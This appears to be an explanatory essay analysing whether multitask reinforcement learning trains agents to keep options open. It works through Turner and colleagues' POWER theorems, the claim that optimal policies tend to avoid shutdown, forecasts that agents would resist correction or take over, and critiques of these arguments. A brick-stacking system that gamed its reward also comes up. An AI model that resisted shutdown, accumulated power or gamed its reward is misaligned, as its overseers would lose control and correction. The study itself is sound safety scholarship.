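# Averaging reward over many training tasks and the payoff of keeping options open

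## The argument from many training tasks to keeping options open

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. The program, called the agent, acts in some setting and receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers may train an agent on one task or on hundreds at once. An argument in AI safety holds that an agent trained on enough different tasks will develop a general tendency to keep its options open and to acquire resources such as money, energy or access, even though nobody asked for this. Such actions help with almost any task, so training will reward them again and again. Whether this happens depends on the details of the training.

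### One robot, one task

A robot vacuum cleaner's environment consists of the rooms and furniture of the flat it cleans, its battery, and the rules by which each move changes them. A reward function scores what the robot does, for example giving 1 for every patch of dirt it picks up and 0 for everything else. The environment and reward function together make a task. The robot's policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that determines each move from what the robot has seen so far.

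An episode is one attempt at the task. Here it starts with the robot on its dock and ends when an hour has passed or the battery runs out. Between episodes, someone does a reset by putting the robot back on the dock, charging it, straightening the chairs and scattering fresh dirt. A reset undoes whatever the robot changed in the flat but does not erase the policy, which training adjusts from one episode to the next.

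The return is the total reward of one episode. Many set-ups give later rewards less weight by using a discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1. Each reward is multiplied by γ once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a patch of dirt ten steps away counts for 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, of its full reward. If γ = 1, it counts in full however late the robot reaches it. The return also varies between episodes because the dirt falls in different places and the policy may choose partly at random. Researchers therefore work with the expected return, which is the average over all the episodes that a policy might produce.

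### Many tasks, one average

Now suppose the same robot must also learn two more tasks, finding lost keys and checking that the windows are shut. The flat stays the same and only the reward function changes. *Scalable Multi-Objective and Meta Reinforcement Learning via Gradient Estimation* (2025) sets up multitask training this way, with one shared environment and a list of reward functions. In *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling*, Corrado, Huang and Hanna (2026) also let the starting states and the workings of the environment differ between tasks. In *Entropy Pacing Policy Optimization for Multi-Task Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a single language model on five kinds of task: issuing operating-system commands, querying databases, navigating a knowledge graph, doing household chores in a text-based world,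 and shopping on the web. A "diverse mix" can therefore mean many goals in one environment or many environments with a goal in each, and the two may not have the same effect on the agent.

The usual objective takes the same form in either case. Write θ for the adjustable numbers in the policy network and Jᵢ(θ) for the expected return of that policy on task i. For k tasks that come up equally often, Corrado and colleagues give the standard objective as

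J(θ) = (1/k) · [J₁(θ) + J₂(θ) + … + Jₖ(θ)]

Training looks for the θ that maximizes this average. *Learning to Adapt* (2026) gives the general version, which weights each task by the probability that the trainer draws it. The tasks and their probabilities together make up the task distribution. Hu and colleagues use an unweighted sum, which ranks policies exactly as the unweighted average does when the number of tasks is fixed.

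Average return can rise even when returns on some tasks fall. Suppose that a habit adds 0.1 to the return on each of nine tasks and subtracts 0.5 on a tenth. The average over the ten rises by 0.04, so the objective favours the habit. Corrado and colleagues treat this as a defect, because an agent can reach a high average by excelling on easy tasks while it does badly on others. Their method starts from the objective of minimising the largest shortfall from a target return on any task, and it shifts practice towards the tasks where the agent is furthest behind. Under that objective, the loss on the tenth task could be enough to rule out the habit. Averaging is very common, but trainers can choose a different objective.

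The sum above also assumes that the policy behaves the same way on all ten tasks, but it doesn't have to. Corrado and colleagues add a label identifying the current task to the policy's input, and a policy with such a label can keep the habit for nine tasks and drop it for the tenth. Hu and colleagues treat the label as optional.

### From useful means to trained habits

The idea that very different goals call for the same means predates multitask training. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", including self-protection and the acquisition of resources. By "drives" he meant tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of a chess-playing robot. It will resist being switched off, since it can't play chess while off, and it will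 try to get more space, time, energy and matter, since these serve almost any goal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, credited Omohundro with the idea, thought the word "drive" misleadingly psychological, and stated what he called the instrumental convergence thesis. According to this thesis, attaining certain things would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, lists keeping one's options open among the candidates from this literature, along with self-preservation, resources and information.

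In its original form, the thesis concerns an agent that already has a goal and works out what would serve it. Observers who do not know the goal can still guess at the means. Tarsney restates the thesis as the claim that an instrumentally rational agent with randomly generated final goals will more likely than not pursue whatever is convergent. The randomness represents the observer's ignorance of the goal. In the argument about training, one agent actually faces many reward functions, one after another, and the training procedure, rather than the agent's own reasoning, finds the behavior that serves them. In principle, such an agent could learn the habit of keeping options open without ever working out what the habit is good for.

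Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, come close to this version. As a rule of thumb, they expect that, other things equal, a policy is more likely to learn goals that correlate more consistently with reward. They grant that a wider range of tasks would remove many accidental correlations, but some might remain. For example, many real-world tasks require an agent to acquire resources, which could lead to that goal being "consistently reinforced". Training on many tasks would then remove habits that suit one task and leave those that suit nearly all. Ngo and colleagues present this only as a possibility.

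Spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

1. A diverse mix of training tasks resembles a sample of many different reward functions.
2. Under most reward functions, actions that preserve options or secure resources help.
3. Training reinforces what helps on average over the tasks.
4. So the trained policy acquires a tendency to preserve options and secure resources.

Comparing training tasks to a sample relies on a strong assumption. People write training tasks for a purpose, and they choose tasks that they can score and want an agent to do well. Even without a random draw, the chosen rewards must be spread across the possible outcomes roughly as randomly drawn rewards would be, at least with regard to options and resources.

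An action preserves options if it leaves more end states reachable than its alternative does. A vacuum cleaner that can roll down a stair but cannot climb one can still reach both floors if it stays upstairs. Resources often keep options open too, as when a full battery brings the far rooms within range. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved that optimal policies tend to preserve options under most reward functions in environments with certain symmetries. Writers sympathetic to the idea also set limits to it. Bostrom allowed that agents without an easy way to acquire resources may often find them not worth the effort. Tarsney concludes that the thesis contains at least an element of truth, but he also proves that no convergent goal, including power, ranks all the options an agent might face. Predicting how an agent will choose between unranked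 options requires knowing something about what it wants.

Reinforcement strengthens behaviour that the agent tried during training and that was followed by a higher score. An action that is useful for many goals may still not be reinforced if the agent never tries it, or if the benefit would arrive only after the episode has ended.

The word "tendency" is also ambiguous. On a modest reading, it means that the trained policy keeps options open in those training tasks where doing so increased reward. The safety worry requires the policy to do the same in new situations, including some where the extra options or resources don't help with the task. Ngo and colleagues describe an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which something like this happened. The agent earned reward by opening boxes and needed one key per box. Boxes outnumbered keys during training, so another key was always worth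 having. At test time keys outnumbered boxes, but the agent still competently collected keys, a resource it now had little use for, since most of them no longer opened anything. Because this was a toy environment that rewarded only one kind of thing, the experiment is evidence that a habit can persist once an agent has it, but not that a broad mix of tasks would instil one.

### The fork

In a small example environment, an agent starts at a fork. Going left leads to end state D, and going right leads to a second junction, where the agent can choose end state A, B or C. The agent cannot turn back, and the episode ends when it reaches an end state. There are four tasks, each of which gives a reward of 1 at a different end state and 0 at the other three. The trainer draws all four tasks equally often. The discount factor is 1 for now, so taking the longer route does not reduce the reward.

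Going right keeps more options open, since it leaves three end states reachable (A, B and C), while going left leaves only D. Across four tasks, each with its reward at a different end state, going right leads to the reward in three.

The four reward functions represent the diverse mix of tasks, and going right suits most of them. If training strengthens what suits most tasks, it should strengthen going right. Turner and colleagues compare left with right in a slightly larger diagram of the same kind, and they suggest that such forks are reasonably common in environments where some actions are irreversible. However, three in four is a count of tasks rather than a sum of reward, since an agent that has gone right still has to finish at the one end state that the task rewards.

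### What to ask of a training mix

In the fork example, we stipulate the rewards, the timing and what the agent knows, but with a real training mix we have to investigate them. Six questions cover most of what we need to find out, and they are best asked in this order.

1. Which rewards do the tasks contain, and how often does each come up? The count of three in four came from spreading the reward evenly over four end states. A trainer could just as well write a thousand tasks that all pay at D.
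2. What does the agent know about its task, and when? It may have the task description before its first move, discover the task at the second junction, or never find out at all. Option value, the gain from being able to choose after learning the task rather than before, depends on the answer.
3. How long do episodes last, how steeply does the discount factor shrink later reward, and what does a reset erase? The benefit of an open choice comes later than the choice itself, and the agent has to be around to collect it.
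4. What carries over from one environment to another? A charged battery is worth nothing in a database query, and "go right" is no guide where there is no fork. A habit that spans a mixed set of environments would have to be more abstract than either.
5. What does the gradient reinforce? Gradient descent is the procedure that adjusts the network's numbers in small steps, each in a direction that should improve the objective. The policy it arrives at can differ from the policy that would score best.
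6. What do tests of the trained model show? An agent that turns right at the fork may be keeping its options open, or it may have learned nothing more than that right usually paid. A useful test has to set up a case in which those two habits lead to different moves.

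## Counting the reward functions that favour keeping options open

At the fork, three of the four tasks give reward for going right. Turner and colleagues proved theorems that extend this kind of count to many environments. They hold the environment fixed, vary the reward function, and work out which first move is optimal for more of the reward functions. They use an optimal policy for each reward function and involve no training, so the agent in effect knows from the start what earns reward and never makes a mistake.

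The environments have finitely many states, the reward at each step depends only on the agent's current state, and the agent continues forever. To fit the fork into this setting, we make A, B, C and D states that the agent cannot leave, so once it reaches one, it collects the same reward at every later step.

Turner and colleagues describe a policy by how often it brings the agent to each state, with later visits discounted:

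visits to state x = Σₜ γᵗ · (probability that the agent is in x at step t)

The list of these numbers, one per state, is a state visit distribution. With γ = 0.9, going left gives 1 visit to the start and 9 discounted visits to D (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …). Going right and then to A gives 1 visit to the start, 0.9 to the junction and 8.1 to A. The policy's value, which is its expected discounted return, is the sum over all states of each number times the reward at that state.

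Rewards enter only at this last step, so the visit distributions available from a state describe the agent's options without reference to any goal. State D has one such distribution and the junction has three. The theorems need not cover options that are never the single best choice for any reward function, such as alternating between two states when the agent could stay in either.

### The POWER of a state

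Turner and colleagues take power to be the ability to achieve a range of goals. Their starting point is the optimal value V*_R(s, γ), the highest value that any policy can get from state s under reward function R. Averaging it over a distribution of reward functions gives the average optimal value of s. As a measure of power this has two faults. It credits the agent with the reward for being in s now, which the agent can no longer influence, and it usually grows without limit as γ approaches 1. The definition of POWER repairs both:

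POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves only future reward. The discounted weights of all future steps, γ + γ² + γ³ + …, add up to γ/(1 − γ), which is 9 when γ = 0.9 and 99 when γ = 0.99. Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ divides by this total, so POWER is an average reward per future step, on the same scale as the rewards.

Suppose now that every state in the fork gets a reward drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent at D collects D's reward forever, and that reward averages 1/2 across draws. An agent at the junction can pick the best of three draws. The chance that n independent draws all fall below x is xⁿ, so the expected best of n draws is n/(n + 1). The junction therefore has POWER 3/4 and D has POWER 1/2, whatever the discount factor. In Turner and colleagues' terms, going right seeks POWER compared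 with going left.

The probability that moving right is optimal requires a separate calculation. In the long run only the end state matters, and each of the four end states is equally likely to have the highest reward. Three of them are on the right, so moving right is optimal with probability 3/4. This equals the junction's POWER only by coincidence. The two figures differ under other reward distributions, as the table shows for rewards that vary only at the end states.

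| Rewards at the four end states | POWER after left | POWER after right | Right strictly best | Left strictly best | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent and uniform from 0 to 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 1 at one state, 0 at the others | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 0 at one state, 1 at the others | 3/4 | 1 | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 |

In the last row, almost any end state is good enough. Going right is still always optimal, but the extra options add no reward in three out of four tasks.

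### What "most" means

POWER depends on the distribution of reward functions. If D is certain to be the only state that gives reward, then D has the highest possible POWER, and going left counts as seeking POWER. To make a general claim about right and left, Turner and colleagues examine what happens when they assign the same rewards to different states.

The orbit of a reward function is the set of all versions of it made by reassigning its rewards among the states. In the fork, a function that gives a reward of 1 at D and 0 elsewhere has an orbit of six, one for each of the four end states, the start and the junction. Turner and colleagues count how many members of an orbit favour each choice. Judged by long-run reward, the version that rewards D favours left, and the three that reward A, B or C favour right. The other two favour neither, since the agent only passes through the start and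 the junction. If the four end states instead have four different rewards, those rewards can be arranged among them in 24 ways, of which 18 favour right and 6 favour left.

A statement holds "for most" reward functions, in their sense, if in every orbit it holds for at least as many reward functions as its opposite does. This is weaker than the ordinary meaning of "most", because a tie is enough. Under an extra condition, roughly that one side offers an option which the other cannot match, they prove that the opposite statement does not hold for most reward functions. The theorems still don't give the size of the majority. For a wider class of decision procedures, Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, reports a later lower bound on the share of parameter settings that lead to seeking power, and this bound rises with the amount of power at stake.

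Distributions over reward functions also have orbits. In the special case of independent uniform rewards, swapping states leaves the distribution unchanged, so its orbit has only one member. That member favours keeping options open, because 3/4 is greater than 1/2.

The count weights every member of an orbit equally. Turner and colleagues note in passing that people may be more likely to specify some members than others, so a majority of the orbit may not be a majority of the tasks in a real training mix.

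### Pairing each reward function with a partner

Proposition 6.9 compares two actions available in the same state. Suppose we can swap some states in pairs so that every visit distribution available after the first action becomes one available after the second. The second action then gives the agent a copy of every option the first gives, and perhaps more. If the agent can reach the states that follow these actions only by taking those actions, the second action is optimal for most reward functions. If the first action also rules out a return to the starting state, the second leads to at least as much POWER for most distributions over reward functions. Both conclusions hold at every discount factor.

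The fork needs one change before the proposition applies, because D lies one step from the start while A, B and C lie two steps away, and no swap of states can make the timing match. Adding an empty corridor K in front of D puts D two steps away as well. We can then swap K with the junction J, and D with A.

Let R be any reward function under which left is strictly better than right. The left path, through K to D, then has a higher value than every path on the right, including the one through J to A. Let R′ be R with the rewards of K and J exchanged and the rewards of D and A exchanged. The path through J to A has the same value under R′ as the path through K to D has under R, and vice versa. So right is strictly better than left under R′.

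Every reward function R that favours left therefore has a partner that favours right. Applying the swap again gives back R, so no two functions that favour left share a partner, and at least as many functions favour right as favour left. In fact, more favour right, because a function that gives reward only at B favours right and is unchanged by the swap, so it isn't the partner of any function that favours left.

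Without the corridor, the conclusion can fail. An agent that goes right must spend one step at the junction, collecting its reward, before it can reach A, B or C. With independent uniform rewards this matters little, and right is still best with probability 1/2 + γ/4, which is 0.725 at γ = 0.9. But suppose the six states carry penalties of 1, 100, 10,000 and so on, each a hundred times the last. A large penalty at the junction can then outweigh everything else, and at γ = 0.9 left is optimal for 55 per cent of the 720 arrangements, even though right still offers three options to left's one.

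### Average reward, shutdown and Pac-Man

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that exact copies that line up step by step are hard to find. In Theorem 6.13, they avoid the timing problem by considering policies that maximise average reward per step over an endless run, which is how they treat the case γ = 1. Rewards that the agent collects on the way don't affect that average. It depends only on the fraction of time the agent eventually spends in each state, which they call a recurrent state distribution.

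Suppose one set of these long-run outcomes contains a copy of another set, and neither shares any states with the remaining outcomes that could be best for some reward function. Then, by the theorem, the optimal policies end up in the larger set for most reward functions. The original fork meets these conditions. Its right-hand set is A, B and C, and any one of them can serve as a copy of D. The penalties that spoiled the count at γ = 0.9 no longer matter, because the agent passes the junction only once in an endless run.

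Corollary 6.14 applies this to single states in which an agent can stay. If the agent can reach several such states, optimal policies tend not to end up in any given one of them. Shutdown is often modelled as one of these states, which the agent enters and never leaves. If the agent could also stay in any of 1,000 other states, and the rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, shutdown has the highest reward with probability 1/1,001. Turner and colleagues conclude that optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown.

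They illustrate this with Pac-Man, a video game in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. In their example position, going left means immediate death and a "game over" screen, while other directions leave thousands of long-run outcomes reachable. They keep the game's rules but discard its score, and let the reward function vary over all the states. For most of these reward functions, the optimal policy avoids the ghost, even though few of them resemble the game's usual score.

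The same reasoning applies to states other than death. If a robot could idle in the exact centre of a room, the corollary implies that optimal policies tend not to stay there, though they may well pass through. An agent cannot pass through a shutdown state, so any policy that ends up elsewhere must avoid shutdown altogether.

### Where the theorems stop

The results cover finite environments in which the agent sees the full state. Turner and colleagues point out that most real tasks hide part of the state and that learned policies are rarely optimal. They expect the main conclusions to hold in these cases too, but leave the proof to later work. The results also require certain sets of outcomes to be similar, and irregular randomness in the environment can break that similarity. A regular layout helps preserve it. For example, if an agent can move freely among three similar rooms, the long-run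 outcomes in each room are copies of those in the others.

POWER changes smoothly with γ, so an action that strictly increases POWER at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues did not show the corresponding link for the probability that an action is optimal, which is a further gap in the average-reward theorem.

Assuming optimal play can even reverse which move counts as seeking power. In an example from Turner and colleagues, an agent has an astronomically large number of possible actions at each step. If it goes left, half of the next actions lead to one end state and half to another. If it goes right, one action leads to a first end state, one leads to a second, and all the rest lead to a third. An optimal agent can therefore choose among three end states by going right, but only two by going left. An agent that learns by trying actions at random will almost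 certainly never find the two rare actions, so going right gives it only one end state. Turner and colleagues define a version of POWER based on the best policy the agent knows about, and going left seeks power by that measure.

An action can be optimal for most reward functions even if it leads to a state with less POWER, so optimal policies do not seek POWER by definition. In another small environment, again with uniform rewards and γ = 1, going north leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and going north-east leads to one with POWER 2/3, but north is optimal with probability 1/3 and north-east with probability 2/3. Going north gives access to every long-run outcome worth having on the north-eastern route, plus one more, so it is worthwhile only if the additional outcome is the best and is otherwise a detour. POWER is a mean of the best attainable values, whereas the probability of being optimal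 measures how often one route beats the other, which Turner and colleagues liken to comparing medians. A large gain in a minority of tasks can therefore raise POWER without changing which route is optimal for most tasks.

### Dreamland

If the number of reachable states determines which option most reward functions favour, adding states should change the result. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states that he calls Dreamland. The agent can move between any two states in Dreamland but can never leave, and it does only something harmless there, such as counting sheep. Once Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of every option available elsewhere. The same theorem that seemed to predict resistance to shutdown then implies that most reward functions favour entering Dreamland.

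Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If we accept the new count, we could easily keep agents harmless by offering them Dreamland. We could reply that a sophisticated agent would see the dream states as much the same and value them about equally, but that means giving up the kind of counting that made shutdown look unlikely.

Suppose D in the fork is divided into ten rooms, and the agent can choose any one of them but can never leave it. If the ten rooms get independent rewards, the best of the thirteen end states is on the left with probability 10/13, or about 77 per cent. If every reward function gives all ten rooms the same reward, they count as a single end state, as D did before, and the probability falls back to 1/4. The map is the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from whether the reward functions distinguish between the rooms.

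This casts doubt on the easy remedy. Adding rooms on the left has no effect on an agent whose reward is highest at B. It helps only if the reward functions vary as much across the harmless states as across everything else, and people who add sheep-counting states have no obvious way to ensure that. The other half of the dilemma is harder to answer. Counting permutations gives every reassignment of rewards equal weight, including ones that give two nearly identical states very different rewards. Turner and colleagues' theorems remain true, but we cannot infer the probability that an agent will resist shutdown from the number of states in a diagram.

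Thorstad makes the same point by considering the agent, which maximises the rewards it has regardless of what it would do if they were shuffled. He gives the example of a person who assigns a value of 1 to helping an old lady across the street and −100 to robbing her. Swapping the two values would make the person a robber, and adding other crimes, such as blackmail and murder, creates many more permutations that favour crime. These permutations do not make the person any more likely to commit a crime. Thorstad's point seems right for a single agent with a single set of values. But if an agent trains on many tasks, some of the shuffled reward functions may be among them. In that case, the objection is a reason to check which ones are.

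### Choices that no count can rank

Tarsney offers a version of the argument that sometimes does not require counting states. He uses decision trees that end in outcomes and allows the agent any utilities over those outcomes, so he does not need discounted rewards. He compares two branches by the lotteries, or probability distributions over outcomes, that each makes available. If the first branch offers every lottery that the second offers and others as well, an agent with randomly generated utilities is more likely to choose the first branch. Survival can fit this pattern, because a destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and a surviving agent may be able to bring about the same lottery by doing nothing.

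The equivalent in the fork would be a passage from the junction to D. With γ = 1, going right could then never be worse than going left, even if D were divided into ten rooms, provided the passage led to all of them. Dreamland reverses the count only because an agent that stays out of it gives up whatever it contains.

Real choices rarely have this form, as Tarsney concedes, because most actions close off some possibilities that others leave open. To compare branches with different outcomes, he has to relabel the outcomes, as Turner and colleagues relabel states, and the guarantee gets weaker. In one of his examples, going up gives three outcomes with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), while going down gives a further choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Down has more options, and swapping the first two outcomes turns the upper lottery into one of the lower ones. But both lower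 lotteries move probability from the first outcome to the second. An agent that prefers the first outcome goes up and one that prefers the second goes down, so the odds are even and the extra option never changes which way the agent goes.

Tarsney proves that no convergent goal ranks every pair of options, using a general construction that we can adapt to four outcomes. On one branch, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three with probability 1/3 each. On the other, it can raise any one outcome to probability 1/2, leaving the rest at 1/6 each. An agent that is content with any outcome but one values the power to avoid that outcome, and expects a utility of 1 on the first branch and 5/6 on the second. An agent that wants exactly one outcome values the power to secure it, and expects 1/3 on the first branch and 1/2 on the second. Which branch a randomly generated agent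 is more likely to take depends on how common each type is, and treating all outcomes alike does not determine how common they are.

The exception is absolute or near-absolute power. An agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty could choose any lottery, so no expected-utility maximiser would prefer any other position. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive, and an agent that would otherwise have little influence might accept large sacrifices or risks to get it. Tarsney therefore expects the thesis to predict more about agents with a real chance of such power. He thinks it may predict relatively little in a world with many powerful parties, where seeking power is risky and closes off other attractive lives.

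### From open options to power over others

The worry about AI concerns resources and control over people. Turner and colleagues conjecture that, for γ close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents. They say that this extrapolates from their results, and that they do not yet formally understand when seeking POWER disempowers other agents. In his dissertation, Turner makes stronger forecasts that his theorems do not prove. He writes that the theorems suggest an agent "would very probably resist correction", and he predicts that most formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world.

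Thorstad separates the steps that such a forecast has to cover. Something may be useful for many goals without many agents pursuing it, because agents have other goals that conflict with pursuing it. He says money would help with much that he wants, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. Agents may also pursue something moderately, without going so far as to permanently disempower humanity. POWER, as Turner and colleagues define it, is a good position from which to achieve one's goals, and an agent could seek it to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales.

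Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, accepts the argument's assumption of random goals and still finds that the argument falls short. He imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires are drawn at random. Every way the world could turn out has the same expected desirability, deviations above and below it are equally likely, and the desirability of one outcome is independent of that of another. In any single choice between two acts, however elaborate, the agent is then as likely to prefer one as the other.

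A bias towards keeping options open appears when an agent makes choices in sequence. In Gallow's example, the agent can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. If it works backwards from its later choices, it compares today's prize with the best of all the others. If it chooses a complete plan at the outset, only one plan takes today's prize and all the rest begin by waiting. Either way, it will probably wait. With four prizes, the probability of waiting is 3/4, as in the fork.

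But Gallow denies that this is a bias towards staying alive. In his example, an agent can either take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Playing opens up more later choices, and an agent with random desires that commits itself to a plan is much more likely to play than to take the safe option. This result depends on death being as likely as anything else to be what the agent wants. That would no longer hold if every reward function gave zero reward after the agent's destruction, and playing would then risk losing later reward. The example therefore shows that counting options does not establish a bias towards survival without a further assumption.

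He similarly argues that a world without other people might contain fewer choices. Humans might threaten an agent's future choices, but other deliberating agents also tend to force more decisions. An agent biased towards acts that allow further choices also need not favour acts that guarantee them. And an act can be more likely than its alternatives but still improbable. People asked for a number up to a billion pick 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but hardly anyone picks either.

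Part of the disagreement between Gallow and Tarsney comes from how finely they describe outcomes. Gallow wants the description to include which act the agent chose, so that calculating digits of π undisturbed and calculating them after a fight count as different outcomes. On that description, no branch contains every outcome another offers, so Tarsney's clearest cases no longer apply. A training reward that scores only the final state fits the coarser description, so the inclusion argument can still apply. If the reward also penalises what the agent did on the way, Gallow's description fits better.

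An agent with a strong tendency to seek power need not take any from others. Tarsney imagines a group ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that whoever suggests a topping gets it. Each person has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody's power reduces anyone else's. He thinks power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and refuse to give way, but he leaves open the formal question of when disempowering others is useful for most goals.

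## Comparing a real set of training tasks with the theorem's reward functions

Suppose the trainer at the fork has a 70% chance of drawing the task that rewards reaching D and a 10% chance of drawing each of the other three tasks. An agent that always goes left gets an average reward of 0.7 per episode. An agent that always goes right averages 0.3, even if it picks the correct end state at the junction every time. On this mix of tasks, always going left is better, although it gives up three of the four end states.

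The count behind the theorems is the same as before. The weight of 0.7 could be on any of the four end states, and in three of those placements right beats left by 0.9 to 0.1. Turner and colleagues picture each member of an orbit casting one vote, and here right wins three to one. But the agent trains on only one placement, which in this case is the one that favours left.

### Who sets the weights

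If the agent picks the correct end state at the junction, going right gives a higher average reward when the tasks at A, B and C together have more than half the weight. If the rewards differ in size, we have to multiply each weight by its reward. For example, a D task that comes up once in ten episodes with a reward of 10 outweighs the other nine episodes if they give a reward of 1 each.

Developers choose these weights for their own reasons. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek collected failures that its employees reported and rebuilt them as training environments. This puts extra weight on work that the employees cared about and earlier models did badly, so the weighting is very different from a random draw over outcomes.

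The weights can also change during training, as in the method of Corrado and colleagues. In its simplest version, the probability of drawing task i is proportional to exp(η · gᵢ), where gᵢ is the agent's shortfall from its target return on that task and η controls how sharply the sampling reacts to it. An agent at the fork that always goes right solves three tasks and fails the one at D. With η = 2, the formula gives D a weight of e²/(e² + 3), or about 0.71, and each other task about 0.10. The agent's habit of going right has then turned an even mix into roughly the lopsided one above.

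### What permutations say about one agent

Thorstad calls permutations motivationally inert, because an agent acts on the values it has and not on shuffled versions of them. But he considers a way they might matter. Perhaps an agent that prefers to shut down could easily have ended up with shuffled values if its design or training environment had been slightly different. Someone who trains many such agents should then expect many of them to avoid shutdown. Thorstad answers that this is hard to assess in a model that contains no training environment and no learning of values. He thinks a capable agent trained in reasonably well-chosen environments may not have come close to having the shuffled values.

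The best reply is that designers may not know which placement they have chosen. Turner and colleagues grant that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but say it may be hard to find one that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking. Thorstad himself describes cases where designers were wrong about where they had placed the reward. One system was supposed to stack a red brick on a blue one, and its reward depended on how high the top of the red brick was when the system released it. The system learned to turn the red brick upright and let it fall.

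The strength of this reply depends on how ignorant the designer is. Suppose a designer means to put the weight of 0.7 on D, but has probability p of putting it on one of the other three end states instead. The mix then favours right with probability p. This probability is 3/4 if the designer has no idea where the weight went, which matches the theorem's count, but only 1/10 if the designer gets it right nine times in ten. Real mistakes also differ from random shuffles. The error in the brick-stacking reward was closely related to what its designers wanted, and they could discover it by watching the robot.

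Developers do look for such errors. In the pipeline described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, several agents attempt each new task, and another reviews their attempts for factual errors, loopholes, and mismatches between the task description and what the verifier scores. These checks apply to one task at a time. A designer's tasks could all pass, and the designer could know exactly what each one rewards, without ever having added up what the whole mix rewards at a given decision point. The ignorance that the reply depends on is therefore quite plausible for option-preserving actions in particular, but a developer with access to the tasks could remove it.

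### A thousand variants of one task

The number of tasks in a mix can be much larger than the number of different reward functions. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a pipeline that inserts bugs into existing codebases and writes a description of each one. A thousand bugs in one program make a thousand tasks, each with its own repair. But the agent works on largely the same files with the same tools, and if one task rewards keeping a backup before editing, most of the others probably do too.

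A standard formula for averages shows how much this can matter. For each task, take the difference between the return from going right and the return from going left. Suppose these n differences have equal variance and every pair has correlation ρ. Their average then varies as much as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent differences. For a thousand tasks with ρ = 0.1, that is about ten. With ρ = 0.5, it is two.

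We can't tell from correlation which way a mix of tasks leans. A thousand variants of a task that favours right will reinforce going right very consistently. But when the tasks are variants of a few designs, the outcome depends on those few designs, and a prediction from counting is less reliable. If each design independently favours right with probability 3/4, a majority of a thousand designs is almost certain to favour right, while a majority of three does so with probability 27/32, or about 84 per cent.

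New environments don't straightforwardly fix this. In *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) distinguish task scaling, which adds goals, constraints and starting conditions under the same rules, from environment scaling, which changes the rules. The rules include the available actions, their effects, what the agent observes and what feedback it gets. Two environments count as the same if the agent can't tell them apart however it probes them, even if their code differs. Zhang and colleagues argue that agents need varied rules to cope with unfamiliar settings.

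In the theorems, only new goals under the same rules enlarge the sample of reward functions. A new environment brings a new map, which may or may not contain a fork. *Agent World Model* (2026) describes a pipeline that generates 1,000 environments for agents that use software tools, in areas such as shopping, social media, finance and travel. If each environment came with a single goal, the result would be 1,000 separate samples, each containing one reward function.

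### Tasks that pay for stopping

The theorem about shutdown covers reward functions whose highest reward can be anywhere, including in states where the agent carries on indefinitely. Many training tasks reward only a finished product. The episode ends when the agent submits an answer, a program or a plan, and a checker then scores it, so an agent that never submits gets no reward.

Suppose the agent at the fork can also wait at the junction indefinitely. With independent uniform rewards and an endless run, waiting is one of five long-run outcomes and is best for a fifth of reward functions. If every training task instead rewards arrival at A, B, C or D, waiting forever is never best, because the training mix leaves out the reassignments in the orbit that would move the reward to waiting.

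Tasks of this kind give the agent a reason to finish and no reward for carrying on afterward, so they don't support the conclusion that it will avoid terminal states. They do support a weaker conclusion, because a person who stops the agent before it submits deprives it of its reward, and having more end states within reach can still help it until then.

### Rewards for actions and for histories

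Turner and colleagues' reward functions score states, but a trainer can also score the agent's actions. Suppose that D contains three buttons that do nothing, and that the agent presses one before the episode ends. Going left now has three continuations, as does going right. If the reward depends only on the end state, the buttons don't matter, and going right is best with probability 3/4 when each end state's reward is drawn independently. If each complete sequence of actions gets its own independent reward, the probability falls to 1/2, because there are three sequences on each side.

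If we pair each action sequence that starts with left with one that starts with right and exchange their rewards, every reward function that favours left becomes one that favours right, and vice versa, so the two groups are the same size. This works in any deterministic environment where episodes have a fixed length and the agent always has the same number of actions, including useless ones, because every first action then begins the same number of sequences. Even an action that leaves the agent powerless is as likely to be best as any other, provided that the agent's later, ineffective actions still count towards the reward.

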